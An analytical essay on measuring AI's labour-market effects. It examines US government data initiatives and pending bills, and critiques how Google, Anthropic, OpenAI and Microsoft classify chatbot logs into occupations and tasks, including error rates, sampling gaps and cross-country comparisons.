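Axios' *Labor Department taps tech giants for AI jobs data* (2026) reports that by late August the department had data-sharing agreements with companies including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Amazon, and that the acting labour secretary, Keith Sonderling, had promised to publish the findings. The Department of Labor's *AI workforce hub* page lists 41 founding partners but no results, and describes the Hub in the future tense.

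The partners include Google, OpenAI and Microsoft, but not Anthropic or ADP, whose data underlie some of the best-known research. Participation is voluntary, and The Conference Board's *The Department of Labor and AI Data Sharing* warns that companies may decline to share data if AI has had sensitive effects on their employees. A company that used AI to train new employees would have more reason to take part than one that used it to replace staff, so the Hub's data could make AI's effects look better than they are.

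### Bills and statistical agencies

Congress has considered three bills that would add to these data:

| Bill | What it would do | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI Workforce PREPARE Act | Write the Hub into law, add AI questions to federal surveys, and make employers disclose AI's role in mass layoffs | Introduced December 2025; Senate subcommittee hearing July 2026 |
| Workforce Transparency Act | Have the Labor Department publish data that employers volunteer about AI use | Before Congress in May 2026 |
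| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Make certain employers report layoffs, hiring, unfilled posts and retraining due to AI | Introduced autumn 2025; before Congress in May 2026 |

Any of them that Congress has not passed will lapse when the new Congress convenes in January 2027, and the sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

The layoff disclosures in the PREPARE Act may miss much of the change. At the July hearing, the economist Liya Palagashvili said that the figures for young workers in exposed fields fit slower hiring better than layoffs (Roll Call, *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts*, 2026). A clinic that leaves posts empty would have no layoff to report. The Clarity Act would cover unfilled posts, but employers would still have to decide whether AI was the reason, and they may overstate its role to seem innovative or understate it to avoid criticism.

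The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026), dated 27 August, gives researchers an official way to sort occupations by exposure to AI. The Census Bureau has planned a question about AI spending for the 2025 round of its Annual Integrated Economic Survey. By mid-2026 it had released only the survey's 2023 data, so at that pace the answers will not appear before the second half of 2027.

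The two agencies are also modernising the Current Population Survey because fewer people respond to it, which makes small groups even harder to study. Newsroom America lists a public webinar on the modernisation for 10 November 2026. According to another Newsroom America notice, the Bureau of Labor Statistics is moving its state figures on job openings and turnover from monthly to annual release. This will make them less useful for spotting a sudden change.

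### The Economic Innovation Group's proposals

In June 2026, Goldschlag made eleven recommendations for the Economic Innovation Group, most of which build on data the government already collects. The most useful would add occupations to the Quarterly Workforce Indicators. The Census Bureau could take these from the occupations people state on their tax returns, or states could require employers to report them. With millions of records, researchers could then track individual occupations, such as secretaries and nurses, in each industry and region.

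Goldschlag would also link these records to the surveys in which firms report whether they use AI. Researchers could then compare secretaries' jobs at clinics that use AI with those at clinics that don't, without relying on exposure scores. But only 10% to 15% of the firms in each round of the Census Bureau's biweekly survey respond, and firms that adopt AI may already have been growing faster than others. He therefore recommends more support for researchers who use confidential records to separate AI's effect from other causes.

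To reduce the delay, he suggests adding the National Directory of New Hires. Employers must report each new hire within 20 days, and states forward the reports at least twice a month, so a hiring slowdown could become visible within weeks. He also recommends annual AI questions for firms, an AI supplement to the Current Population Survey, and a standard method for AI companies to turn their usage logs into task statistics, which would make figures from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI easier to compare.

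These remain proposals, but some states have begun to collect the missing information. Washington requires employers to report occupation codes, and Beech notes that a growing number of states have added details such as job titles and hours to their wage records. The national indicators still lack occupation data, and Goldschlag expects coordinating the states' different systems to be difficult.

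## Can a conversation be matched to the right occupation and task?

A standard method would make the companies' task statistics easier to compare, but they could still all be wrong in the same way. In most log studies, a language model has to infer a conversation's occupation and task from its text. Iscenko and colleagues consider their labels good enough to show broad patterns of AI use. Bick and colleagues argue that a classifier cannot assign O*NET tasks correctly without information about the user's occupation.

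### Why the user's occupation matters

Many O*NET activities combine something a person does with the reason for doing it. Bick and colleagues give the example of an economics professor who asks AI to help analyse data for a research project. O*NET classes this as "Research topics in area of expertise", one of the ten most important activities for that occupation. A classifier given only the request may label it "Analyze data to identify trends, relationships, or patterns" instead. That label describes the conversation well, but O*NET doesn't list it for economics professors. When a researcher converts activities into occupations, the professor's request adds to the total for some other job.

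The companies accept that missing context can lead to a wrong label. Handa and colleagues warned in the first Claude study that a question about nutrition could come from a dietitian or from somebody planning their own diet. If a medical secretary pastes in an insurer's letter, Google's summaries should include her purpose because the letter mentions the rejected claim, but they can't if she asks only for a more polite way to phrase a sentence. The dispute is over how often such errors occur and whether they cancel out.

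### Google's test on artificial conversations

Real logs contain no correct answers to check the labels against, so Iscenko and colleagues created conversations with known answers. They picked O*NET tasks and household activities at random and had a Gemini model write requests that people doing them might plausibly send. This produced 16,050 work requests and 2,751 others. Some were fragments of a single sentence, some had messy attachments such as meeting transcripts, and many included typos or abbreviations. Google then summarised, clustered and labelled them, following the same main steps as for real logs.

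The classifier correctly distinguished work from non-work in 93.7% of a sample split evenly between the two. Its accuracy on occupations and tasks fell steeply as the categories became narrower. The last two columns of the table come from separate tests in which people looked at real clusters.

| Level | Number of categories | Correct on artificial conversations | Same label as most human raters | Raters called the label reasonable |
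|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major occupation group | 23 | 71.6% | 85% | 96.1% |
| Minor occupation group | 98 | 58.4% | 83% | Not tested |
| Occupation title | 1,016 | 42.5% | Not tested | 92.8% |
| Exact task | 18,797 | 22.6% | Not tested | 85.8% |

Random guessing would pick the right task about once in 19,000 attempts, so 22.6% accuracy is over 4,000 times better than chance. The text evidently contains a lot of information about the task, but more than three-quarters of the task labels were wrong.

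When the classifier chose the wrong major group, it tended to choose one similar to the right group. It confused management with business and finance, and sales with office support, more often than the sizes of those groups would predict. ATLAS can therefore support the claim that office jobs account for more AI use than kitchen jobs, but a comparison between managers and financial specialists is much less reliable.

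The accuracy figures may be too high or too low. Google counts a cluster as correct if its label matches the most common true category among its conversations. If 14 of the 27 conversations in a cluster are a billing clerk's work and 13 are a medical secretary's, labelling the whole cluster as billing work counts as fully correct. Accuracy per conversation is therefore probably lower. Gemini may also have supplied more context than real users do, or used phrasing that another Gemini model can easily recognise. The figures could also be too low, because a request written for one task can fit another task better, and Google counts the better match as an error.

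These results also give a rough idea of how much knowing the user's occupation would help. Each O*NET task belongs to one occupation, so a correct task label requires the correct occupation. The classifier found the right occupation 42.5% of the time and the right task 22.6% of the time, so when it had the right occupation, it chose the right task about 53% of the time. Knowing everyone's occupation might therefore more than double its accuracy on tasks. The real gain would probably be smaller, because a conversation that gives few clues about the occupation probably gives few about the task. Google's own results support Bick and colleagues' argument, but they also suggest that nearly half of the task labels would be wrong even if Google knew every user's job.

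### What agreement with human raters shows

Google also had three of its own raters choose labels for 120 real work clusters, spending up to four minutes on each. In 85% of the cases where at least two raters chose the same major group, Gemini had chosen it too.

Some agreement happens by luck, so Google also reports Cohen's kappa, which measures how far agreement exceeds what luck would produce:

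κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Google tested how well Gemini separates work from non-work in public ChatGPT conversations, and Gemini again matched the majority 85% of the time. Kappa for this test is 0.71, because with only two categories chance would produce agreement about half the time. The same 85% gives a kappa of 0.83 for the 23 major groups, where chance agreement is only about 12%.

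The three human raters also disagreed at times. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two raters, was 0.68 for them on major groups and 0.69 with Gemini included. On minor groups, adding Gemini raised it from 0.57 to 0.61. Gemini is therefore about as good at this classification as another person would be.

However, the raters read the same kind of cluster summary that Gemini used, so they lacked the same information. If a summary leaves out that a letter concerned a patient's insurance, Gemini and all three raters may agree on the wrong occupation. The test shows that Gemini classifies summaries much as people do, but it doesn't resolve Bick and colleagues' objection, because nobody involved knew the users' occupations.

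### Why the two tests diverge

A sample of 120 clusters is too small to test agreement on thousands of occupations or tasks, so Google showed the raters Gemini's label for each cluster. It asked them to judge, yes or no, whether most of the cluster's activities fit the label or came close enough that the mismatch would not distort the economic meaning. The raters approved 85.8% of the task labels, although Gemini had found the exact task only 22.6% of the time in the artificial conversations.

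Much of this gap could come from overlap between tasks. Suppose a letter about a rejected claim fits four O*NET tasks equally well, each from a different occupation. Google would count only one as correct in the artificial test, so a classifier that picked among the four at random would score 25%. A rater asked whether the chosen task was reasonable would approve it every time.

People are also more likely to accept an answer when they see it first. Google's two tests on major groups give some idea of the size of this effect. Raters chose the same label as Gemini 85% of the time when they picked one themselves, and approved 96.1% of Gemini's labels when shown them. The gap could be wider for exact tasks, where there are more near-matches to accept, but Google has no figures for raters choosing tasks without seeing Gemini's label.

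*How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of the software tools that AI agents call on, avoids this problem by having people classify the tools without seeing the AI's choice. Fourteen people with graduate training in machine learning assigned tools, or the servers that offer them, to O*NET's task hierarchy. At the broadest level of the hierarchy, they agreed with the AI 74% of the time for tools and 78% for servers. At narrower levels, even two AI models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, agreed with each other less than 70% of the time.

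The 85.8% approval rate and the 22.6% from the artificial test are better understood as measuring different things, though Iscenko and colleagues suggest treating them as bounds on how far to trust the task labels. The approval rate is good evidence that conversations under a task usually involve similar work. Counting the interactions that belong to one particular task requires exact labels, and the artificial test suggests that most of those are wrong.

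### How the logs compare with a survey

Bick and colleagues checked logs from three companies against their own survey, in which workers name their occupation before they see a list of its activities. They made the comparison using O*NET's 332 intermediate work activities, which are broader than tasks. Anthropic labels Claude conversations by task, so the researchers had to convert its data to these activities.

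For the survey, they counted every case of a worker using AI for an activity and calculated each activity's share of the total. They then measured how closely these shares matched those in the logs, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no linear relationship:

| Comparison | 332 activities | 332 activities, by rank | 37 groups | 9 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey and ChatGPT | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
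| Survey and Claude | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Survey and Copilot | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| ChatGPT and Claude | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| ChatGPT and Copilot | 0.26 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| Claude and Copilot | 0.08 | 0.62 | 0.17 | 0.04 |

All six correlations in the first column are below 0.4, so the logs differ from each other as well as from the survey. ATLAS is missing because Google has not published its task-level data.

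The logs are also much more concentrated. The ten largest activities account for 46% of use in the Claude data, 53% for ChatGPT and 61% for Copilot, compared with 22% in the survey. The next table shows the largest activity in each source:

| Activity | Survey | ChatGPT | Claude | Copilot | Workers whose occupation includes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit written materials or documents | 0.1% | 15.1% | 3.7% | 1.6% | 2.4% |
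| Design computer systems or applications | 2.0% | 0.5% | 16.7% | 0.1% | 11.5% |
| Gather information from paper or digital sources | 0.5% | 3.5% | 0.7% | 23.2% | 6.6% |
| Direct organisational operations or procedures | 4.1% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 43.0% |

More than 15% of ChatGPT use falls under editing, an activity that O*NET lists only in occupations that employ 2.4% of workers. Many people in other occupations also edit, but O*NET files their editing under whatever they are producing, such as a report or a legal document. Bick and colleagues conclude that activities with generic names act as catch-alls when classifiers have no information about the user's job.

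Frequency of use offers another possible explanation. Bick and colleagues write the number of chats about a task as

chats = share of work × adoption rate × chats per use

The survey measures only the share of work and the adoption rate, so a task that takes many chats will have a larger share in the logs even if every label is right. This could explain the editing figure on its own only if each use of AI for editing involved well over a hundred times as many messages as other uses, which is hard to believe. The same calculation for software design in the Claude data gives a factor of about ten, which is plausible for a product popular with programmers. The catch-all explanation is therefore convincing for editing but much less necessary for software.

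Microsoft's Copilot study also did not separate work from personal use, so a shopper comparing washing machines could add to the total for the activity "Obtain information about goods or services". The survey, by contrast, counted only use for people's jobs.

The disagreement also looks smaller when activities are compared by rank, as in the second column of the correlation table. Ranking limits the influence of extreme cases, and a single activity accounts for between half and nearly two-thirds of the total squared difference between each log and the survey. Activities that rank high in one log usually rank fairly high in the others, even though their exact shares differ widely.

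The survey is also an imperfect standard. A secretary can report using AI for editing only if editing is among the ten activities on her screen, so the survey's 0.1% depends on how O*NET divides up work, just as ChatGPT's 15.1% depends on how a classifier labels chats. When Bick and colleagues asked about basic activities in earlier rounds, writing was the most common use, as it is in OpenAI's data. They suggest that companies sort chats by basic activity instead of by O*NET task. This would fit the information in the logs, but it would make the results harder to connect to occupations and official employment figures.

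### How small error rates distort small categories

Suppose a log contains 10,000 work conversations, of which 100 belong to medical secretaries. The classifier correctly identifies 50 of them. It also wrongly assigns 0.5% of the remaining 9,900 conversations to medical secretaries, which adds about 50. The published total of about 100 is nearly correct, but about half the conversations in it come from other occupations, so they would also make up about half the evidence in any description of what medical secretaries do with AI.

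The measured trend can also be wrong even when the total is correct. If secretaries doubled their use to 200 of the 10,000 conversations, the classifier would correctly identify 100 of them and wrongly add 49 others, so measured use would rise by only about 50%. If secretaries stopped using AI altogether, the classifier would still assign 50 conversations to them.

The same arithmetic applies to the split between work and non-work. Google measured its 93.7% accuracy on a sample that was half work, but it labels only 13.5% of Gemini App and AI Mode conversations as work. Suppose the classifier gets 6.3% of each kind wrong. If 824 of 10,000 conversations were for work, it would correctly label 772 of them and mislabel 578 of the other 9,176 as work. The total of 1,350 matches Google's 13.5%, but the true share would be 8.2%. More than four in ten of the conversations labeled as work would not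 be about work, and Google would still assign them an occupation and a task.

If all the errors were work conversations that the classifier missed, the true share would instead be about 15.4%. The 93.7% figure combines both kinds of error, so we can't tell from it which case is closer to the truth. Real personal conversations may also be easier to recognise than artificial ones, since a request for a film recommendation rarely looks like work.

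Evidence from real conversations is limited. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, tested an AI classifier that separates work, coursework and personal use. The classifier's labels matched hand-made labels for 88% of 194 conversations, and the rate ranged from 84% in Nigeria to 94% in India. The test left out ambiguous cases, which a classifier is most likely to get wrong.

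### What the errors do to task saturation

Wrong labels rarely change whether a popular task counts as used, but even a tiny error rate can bring a rare task to the threshold of 25 users. In a log of a million work conversations, each from a different user, a classifier would only have to mislabel one conversation in 40,000 as that task. In a larger log, an even lower error rate would be enough, because the threshold would still be 25.

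At an accuracy of 22.6%, about 774,000 of the million labels would be wrong, an average of 41 for each O*NET task. If these errors were spread evenly, almost every task would pass. Only about a fifth of tasks pass in ATLAS, so if its real error rate is similar to that in the artificial test, the errors must be concentrated in relatively few tasks. Catch-all tasks would produce this pattern, and so would Google's practice of labelling whole clusters at once.

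Classification errors can hide real AI use when they favor popular tasks. For example, if an occupation has 20 tasks and its workers use AI for eight of them, its saturation should be 40%. If the sample has 40 users for each of the eight, but the classifier assigns half of them to popular tasks in other occupations, each task is left with 20 users. That is below the 25-user threshold, so measured saturation falls to zero. The popular tasks probably met the threshold already, so saturation in their occupations doesn't change.

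The opposite can happen in occupations whose task descriptions resemble common chatbot requests. Document management specialists are among the most saturated occupations in ATLAS. They may use AI for most of their work, or ATLAS may be matching their tasks to conversations from other people who organise files. Outsiders can't tell which without task-level data and users' job titles.

A classifier will also find more tasks if its prompt allows looser matches. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) classifies public ChatGPT conversations with a prompt that keeps any task sharing a core skill with the conversation, even if the subject differs. Under that rule, a request to calculate an equilibrium constant counts as the task of calculating amounts of chemicals.

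Microsoft's researchers try to limit false detections with a different kind of threshold. It is a minimum share of use, so collecting more conversations doesn't make it easier to pass. In *AI in the Enterprise*, Counts, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in the company's office software. They dropped any activity with less than 0.05% of use, which left 169 of the 332 activities in their main sample. Google could not apply the same cutoff to exact tasks because there are so many that the average task has only about 0.005% of use.

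Another option would be to correct the figures for known errors. Iscenko and colleagues raise the possibility of using the pattern of the classifier's mistakes to reassign some interactions to categories it often overlooks. This could improve the totals, but only if the classifier makes the same mistakes on real conversations as on artificial ones.

### Do people classify jobs any better?

Iscenko and colleagues point out that people also disagree about how to classify jobs. Wesley Mellow and Hal Sider found in 1983 that 17% of workers in the Current Population Survey disagreed with their employers about their major occupation group, and 42% about their detailed occupation. In a 1992 study by Nancy Mathiowetz, the figures were 24% and 48%. There were only 11 major groups at the time, so Gemini's error rate of about 28% across 23 groups seems reasonable by comparison.

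The comparison has limits, because a worker and an employer both know what the job involves and disagree only about what to call it, while Gemini often lacks this information. Still, the older studies give good reason not to treat survey answers as the truth. If Bick and colleagues' survey assigns a worker to the wrong occupation, she sees the wrong ten activities. She can leave the irrelevant ones blank, but she can't report work that isn't listed.

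Google also replies that broader categories reduce the errors. When Google grouped tasks into five types, based on work by the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson, the classifier chose the right type 70.4% of the time. For household activities, merging categories that differ only in details people rarely mention, such as whether a child lives with the user, raised accuracy at the most detailed level from 23.7% to 32.4%.

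Grouping removes a labeling error when the wrong label and the right one fall into the same group. Bick and colleagues' comparison shows that they often don't. With only nine groups, the ChatGPT and Claude data have a correlation of 0.94 with each other, but neither has a correlation above 0.58 with the survey. Even with five task types, nearly three in ten of Google's labels were wrong.

### What would settle the dispute

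The most useful evidence would come from logs linked to users' actual occupations. Chin and Richmond have the closest data to this. They classified more than 800,000 work messages by content, all from ChatGPT users who had stated their role. They then checked whether the activity in each message belonged to the sender's occupation group, such as finance or marketing, or was very similar to one that did.

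Only 21.8% of the messages matched the sender's own group, while 16.8% matched a different one. The rest were too generic to indicate much about anyone's occupation. Among the occupation-specific messages, 28% to 77% matched a different group, depending on the sender's occupation. The true share of mismatches may be higher, because the study left out messages about work outside its eight groups, such as health care.

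Chin and Richmond interpret these mismatches as a sign that AI helps people take on work from other occupations. Some mismatches probably do reflect this, but a designer's message about promotional material could also be ordinary design work that the classifier labeled as marketing, and the study can't distinguish the two. Either way, the results are a strong reason not to infer people's jobs from their messages.

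OpenAI also has job titles for many business users. In *How Organizations Use AI*, Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026) linked these titles to 8.7 million classified messages from 973 organisations, so they could compare occupations without guessing users' jobs. But they sorted the messages into OpenAI's own task categories, which can't be used to check O*NET labels. Counts and colleagues used both O*NET activities and job titles, but they applied the titles to a separate classification of what users wanted.

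None of these studies asked users which task they were doing. Yin and Ogut note that no representative survey of workers records how much time people spend using AI for each O*NET task. A company could fill part of this gap by asking a random sample of consenting users, right after a conversation, what their job is and which of its O*NET tasks the conversation was for. It could then run a classifier on the same conversations twice, once with the user's occupation included and once without. If including the occupation made the labels much more accurate, Bick and colleagues would be right about the main cause of the errors. If it made little difference, the overlap between O*NET tasks would be the bigger problem, and companies would do better to publish broader categories.

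## Which users and uses do the data leave out?

Even a perfectly accurate classifier can label only the conversations it receives. Google's sample leaves out much of the AI use that organisations pay for, and no provider's logs include people who use only a competitor's product. These gaps matter more because the missing use probably differs from the use in the data.

### What ATLAS cannot classify

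If a medical secretary asks the ordinary Gemini App for help with a letter to an insurer, her conversation can enter ATLAS, but a colleague's can't if it goes through the clinic's account with Workspace, Google's office software for organisations. If the clinic's billing software writes such letters using the paid Gemini API, ATLAS misses those too, because Google doesn't log the API's text.

Iscenko and colleagues list other omissions, including Google Cloud's services for companies, Google Translate, the AI Overviews that appear above search results, and Antigravity, a tool for coding with AI agents. Among the omitted products, Workspace has over 3 billion users and AI Overviews over 2.5 billion, though many Workspace users may never use its AI features. ATLAS also excludes files that people attach to their chats, so the classifier has very little information about the task when a secretary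 uploads an insurer's letter and types a one-line instruction.

Coding agents may be the most serious gap, because people use them so heavily. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, but ATLAS contains no equivalent data for Google's coding agent.

For the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland, Google can count API requests but can't classify their content. Much API use is for programming, so ATLAS understates computing's share of work interactions in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that includes much of Europe, and overstates the share of other work there. For example, arts, design and media occupations account for 9.4% of work interactions in OECD countries and 15.9% elsewhere. If the missing European requests would add a fifth to the OECD total and none involved these occupations, the 9.4% would fall to 7.8%, making the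 gap wider than the published figures show.

### How free requests may tilt the picture of work

Because of the missing text, ATLAS's occupation and task figures use only free API requests. Students, hobbyists and developers trying out an idea probably send many of these. A company whose software answers thousands of customers a day is more likely to pay.

Anthropic's data on its own API give some idea of how paying businesses use AI. Customer service is a common use, including automated help with payments and bills. Anthropic found that sales outreach and automated trading at least doubled their shares of API use between November 2025 and February 2026. If Google's paying customers use AI in similar ways, ATLAS underestimates its use in customer service, sales and finance.

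The error from sampling only free requests could be large. Suppose customer service makes up 2% of free requests and 12% of paid ones, and there are four paid requests for every free one. Its share of all requests would be (2 + 4 × 12) ÷ 5 = 10%, but the sample would show 2%. The error for programming is harder to predict, because both experiments and finished products involve a lot of code.

Adding paid requests might not fully solve the problem, because ATLAS counts users when it decides whether a task is in use. An automated system may send all its requests from one account. If Google treats that account as one user, a company that automates a million insurance letters would count less toward the threshold than 25 people who each ask about one letter.

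The missing company accounts may also explain why work makes up a smaller share of ATLAS conversations in the United States and the European Union than in much of Africa. Iscenko and colleagues suggest that people who pay for mobile data by the megabyte have less reason to chat for fun. They also acknowledge that companies in rich countries may be more likely to buy enterprise subscriptions, which ATLAS excludes. For example, if 30 of every 100 American conversations were for work, and 20 of those 30 went through company accounts, ATLAS would include only 80 conversations, 10 of them for work. The work share would fall from 30% to 12.5%.

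### Each provider sees only its own customers

One company's users differ from the workforce and from other companies' users. Yin and Ogut report that computer and mathematical occupations account for 32% of consumer conversations with Claude and 52% of its enterprise use, but 3.4% of American employment. Food preparation workers make up 8.8% of employment and 0.7% of conversations.

Many people also use more than one AI product. A secretary might plan holidays with Gemini and write letters with the Microsoft Copilot her employer provides. Google would see only the holiday planning. In its map of AI use for work, Google assumes that people don't use different products for work and private life, which is doubtful wherever employers choose the software.

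A change in a provider's customers can therefore look like a change in the economy. If a hospital chain moves its secretaries from Gemini to Copilot, medical secretaries' AI use falls in Google's data and rises in Microsoft's, even though they use AI as much as before.

Similarly, the average value of the tasks people bring to Claude, which Anthropic estimates from the hourly pay of workers who do them, fell from $49.30 to $47.90 in early 2026. Anthropic attributes most of the drop to simple questions about things like sport and weather, and to programmers moving from the chat product to the API. A Super Bowl advertising campaign had brought in many first-time users, according to PPC Land's *Experienced Claude users succeed 10% more and the gap is widening*. An economist who saw only the wage figure might conclude that AI was spreading to lower-paid work.

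### What happens when a log becomes a job score

Researchers often turn usage logs into a score for each occupation, then check whether employment changed more in occupations with high scores. Yin and Ogut tested how much the result depends on which company's logs the scores come from. They built ten scores from Claude and Copilot data and used each in the same analysis of 13.1 million survey records of American workers from 2015 to 2024.

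Higher exposure was associated with lower employment after 2022 on all ten scores, but the largest estimate was 1.9 times the smallest. The estimates also varied with the date of the log. An increase in exposure of one standard deviation (a typical difference between occupations) was associated with employment 0.12 percentage points lower using the first release of Claude data and 0.22 points lower using the latest release, even though the employment records were identical.

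Yin and Ogut also compared Claude's consumer and enterprise data and found estimates with opposite signs in every release. They attribute this to the two groups of users having different occupations. That explanation is not entirely convincing, because the positive enterprise estimates were too uncertain to distinguish from zero and the two channels differ in more than their users. Claude Code, for instance, breaks one programming job into many API requests.

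To correct for the mix of users, they calculate how overrepresented each occupation is:

ψ = occupation's share of conversations ÷ occupation's share of employment

Computing occupations account for 32% of conversations in the consumer data but 3.4% of employment, so ψ, the ratio of the two shares, is about 9. For food preparation, it is about 0.08. Dividing an occupation's score by ψ replaces its share of conversations with its share of employment. For a score that combines Claude use with predicted capability, this adjustment shrank the estimated employment effect by 93%, to almost nothing. For Copilot, whose users resemble the workforce more closely, the effect shrank by 42%.

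The correction has a problem of its own, however. In a simplified version, the original score is AI's applicability to an occupation multiplied by the occupation's share of conversations. Here are two invented occupations to which AI is equally applicable:

| | Applicability | Share of conversations | Share of employment | Original score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation A | 0.5 | 5% | 1% | 2.5 | 0.5 |
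| Occupation B | 0.5 | 1% | 4% | 0.5 | 2.0 |

The original score puts A far ahead because its workers use this product a lot, while the corrected score puts B far ahead because more people work in it. Neither score shows that workers in A and B are equally exposed. In the real data, the correction moved three very large occupations (customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers) to the top of the ranking, replacing statistical assistants, computer programmers and actuaries.

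So the 42% and 93% may measure more than selection. Even without this correction, the evidence that results depend on the choice of log is strong enough that an analysis of one provider's data should be repeated on another's before anyone draws conclusions about employment.

For some purposes, rankings should account for the size of each occupation. Yin and Ogut imagine a government dividing a $10 billion retraining fund among exposed occupations. Under a ranking based on Claude's users, $3.87 billion would go to occupations with above-median pay in which more than 60% of workers have degrees. Weighting by employment would move that money towards middle-wage jobs. A ranking based on use would also miss workers whom AI has already replaced, because they no longer have work conversations to record.

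### Why small occupations disappear

Google's privacy rule removes clusters with fewer than ten users, so it affects small occupations much more than large ones, even when workers in both use AI equally often.

If an occupation has 20,000 workers worldwide and 30% of them use Gemini for work, a 1% sample of those 6,000 users would include 60 people. If those 60 were spread evenly across 12 topics, each topic would have five users, and Google would delete all 12 clusters. With the same habits, an occupation of two million workers would have 500 sampled users per topic, and Google would keep all 12 clusters.

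Some of the small occupation's requests would stay in the data because they would be grouped with similar requests from other people. A request for a more polite e-mail looks much the same from any profession, though it may be counted under a different job. Tasks specific to a small occupation are the most likely to be left out.

Google applies the ten-user minimum again when it divides the data further, for instance by country and occupation, so a job that appears in the worldwide figures can be missing from those for a small country. The rule also affects the count of languages, which is 143 in ATLAS but higher in reality, according to Iscenko and colleagues. A bigger sample would recover some of the missing use without weakening privacy.

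### American job lists in other countries

Google sorts work from around the world into American occupations. If a job has no American equivalent, the classifier assigns it to the nearest match. Iscenko and colleagues argue that this is a limited problem because O*NET's tasks are fairly general, and countries often differ more in how they combine tasks into jobs than in the tasks themselves.

That defence is reasonable for the task labels but weaker for occupations. Graphic designers and photographers are among the occupations most overrepresented outside the OECD, where work conversations are about twice as likely to include a generated image or video. Designers there may be especially keen on Gemini, but shopkeepers may also be making their own posters, which a classifier would label as design work.

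Iscenko and colleagues also acknowledge that, outside the United States, Google's current method can't compare an occupation's share of AI use with its share of jobs. If 10% of a country's work-related AI conversations concern farming, that would be a lot where 2% of workers farm and very little where 60% do.

### How AI use rises with national income

Google and Anthropic both find that people in richer countries use more AI. In ATLAS, 1% higher GDP per person is associated with 0.9% more conversations per person. Anthropic found 0.7% more for Claude in August 2025. A country with ten times another's GDP per person would have about eight times the use per person by Google's figure, and about five times by Anthropic's.

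Anthropic does not adjust for market share, so its figure describes only the spread of Claude. Google tries to estimate use of all chatbots by dividing Gemini use by Gemini's share of the market. If two countries each have 10 Gemini conversations per 100 people, but Gemini has 20% of the market in one and 50% in the other, Google would estimate 50 chatbot conversations per 100 people in the first and 20 in the second.

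The market shares come from StatCounter, a web traffic company that records how often people click through to websites from each chatbot. Google has to assume that these clicks reflect conversations. If Gemini's users click on fewer links than ChatGPT's, Gemini's market share will look too small and total AI use too large. StatCounter doesn't cover AI Mode, so Google assumes that wherever the Gemini App is less popular than average, AI Mode is less popular to the same degree.

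An error that varies with income would change the 0.9, but an error of the same proportion in every country wouldn't, because it would multiply every estimate by the same number. The adjustment is also sensitive to small errors where Gemini has few users, since mistaking a 4% share for 2% doubles the estimate. Still, the adjustment doesn't create the pattern, because Google finds a strong link with income in the unadjusted data too.

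Anthropic includes only countries with at least 200 conversations in its sample of a million. A small, poor country stays in only if its people use Claude a fair amount, which probably makes the link between income and use look weaker than it is. The two companies may also measure GDP differently, so Google's larger coefficient does not necessarily mean a larger gap in AI use between countries. Google's chart uses purchasing power parity, which allows for lower prices in poor countries and so narrows income gaps, while Anthropic's is labelled only in US dollars. If one country were 10 times as rich as another at purchasing power parity and 30 times as rich at market exchange rates, Google's coefficient of 0.9 would imply eight times as much AI use in the richer country. Anthropic's 0.7 would imply more than ten times as much, if Anthropic used market rates.

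Rankings of individual countries are less reliable than the overall pattern. Google puts Peru, Colombia and Argentina in the top 40% of countries for AI use per person, but Anthropic puts all three in the lower half for Claude use. The two datasets are eight months apart, but Claude's limited reach in Latin America is a likelier explanation for the difference. Google's separate map of API use records the server's location, so a Mexican company's chatbot that runs on a server in Texas counts as American use.

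Internet access explains part of the gap in AI use between rich and poor countries. When Google divides by the number of internet users instead of the whole population, its figure for sub-Saharan Africa nearly triples but is still lower than the figure for rich countries.

### Microsoft's count of people

Microsoft instead measures the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in a given period. According to Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), the estimate starts from telemetry, the usage data that software sends back to its maker. Microsoft then adjusts for differences between countries in devices, operating systems, internet access and population.

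| | Google | Anthropic | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it counts | Gemini App and AI Mode conversations | Claude.ai conversations on Free and Pro plans | People who used generative AI |
| Divided by | Whole population | People aged 15 to 64 | People aged 15 to 64 |
| Main adjustment | Gemini's share of chatbot web traffic | None for market share | Devices, operating systems and internet access |
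| Period | April 2026 | August 2025 | January to March 2026 |

A count of people is easier to interpret than a count of conversations, because a few heavy users can't raise it much. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) puts the worldwide share of people using AI at 17.8%, up from 16.3% a quarter earlier. The United Arab Emirates had the highest share, at 70.1%, and the United States ranked 21st, at 31.3%.

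In May 2026, 62% of American adults under 65 told the Real-Time Population Survey that they used generative AI, about twice Microsoft's estimate for the United States. Some of them may use it less than once a quarter, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Microsoft has to estimate use on devices it can't observe. If it underestimates AI use on iPhones, for example, countries where iPhones are common will rank too low.

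Europe's position raises the same doubt. Microsoft's figure for France is 47.8%, well above the American one, but Iscenko and colleagues cite worker surveys that consistently find more AI use in the United States than in Europe. Both could be right, since the surveys cover use at work and Microsoft's figure covers all use, but France would need a great deal of private use to make up the difference. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) concedes that its measure isn't perfect and says the company expects to add other indicators. Until it does, the measure is probably better for following one country over time than for ranking countries.

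### What outsiders can check

Anthropic publishes data with its Economic Index reports, including how often each O*NET task appears in chat and API use. Yin and Ogut could build and test their scores because these files were public. Google had not published task-level ATLAS data by August 2026, and it restricts the final dataset to a small team of its own researchers. Outsiders can check the arithmetic in Google's report but can't recalculate task saturation with a different threshold or see which tasks a suspicious result depends on.

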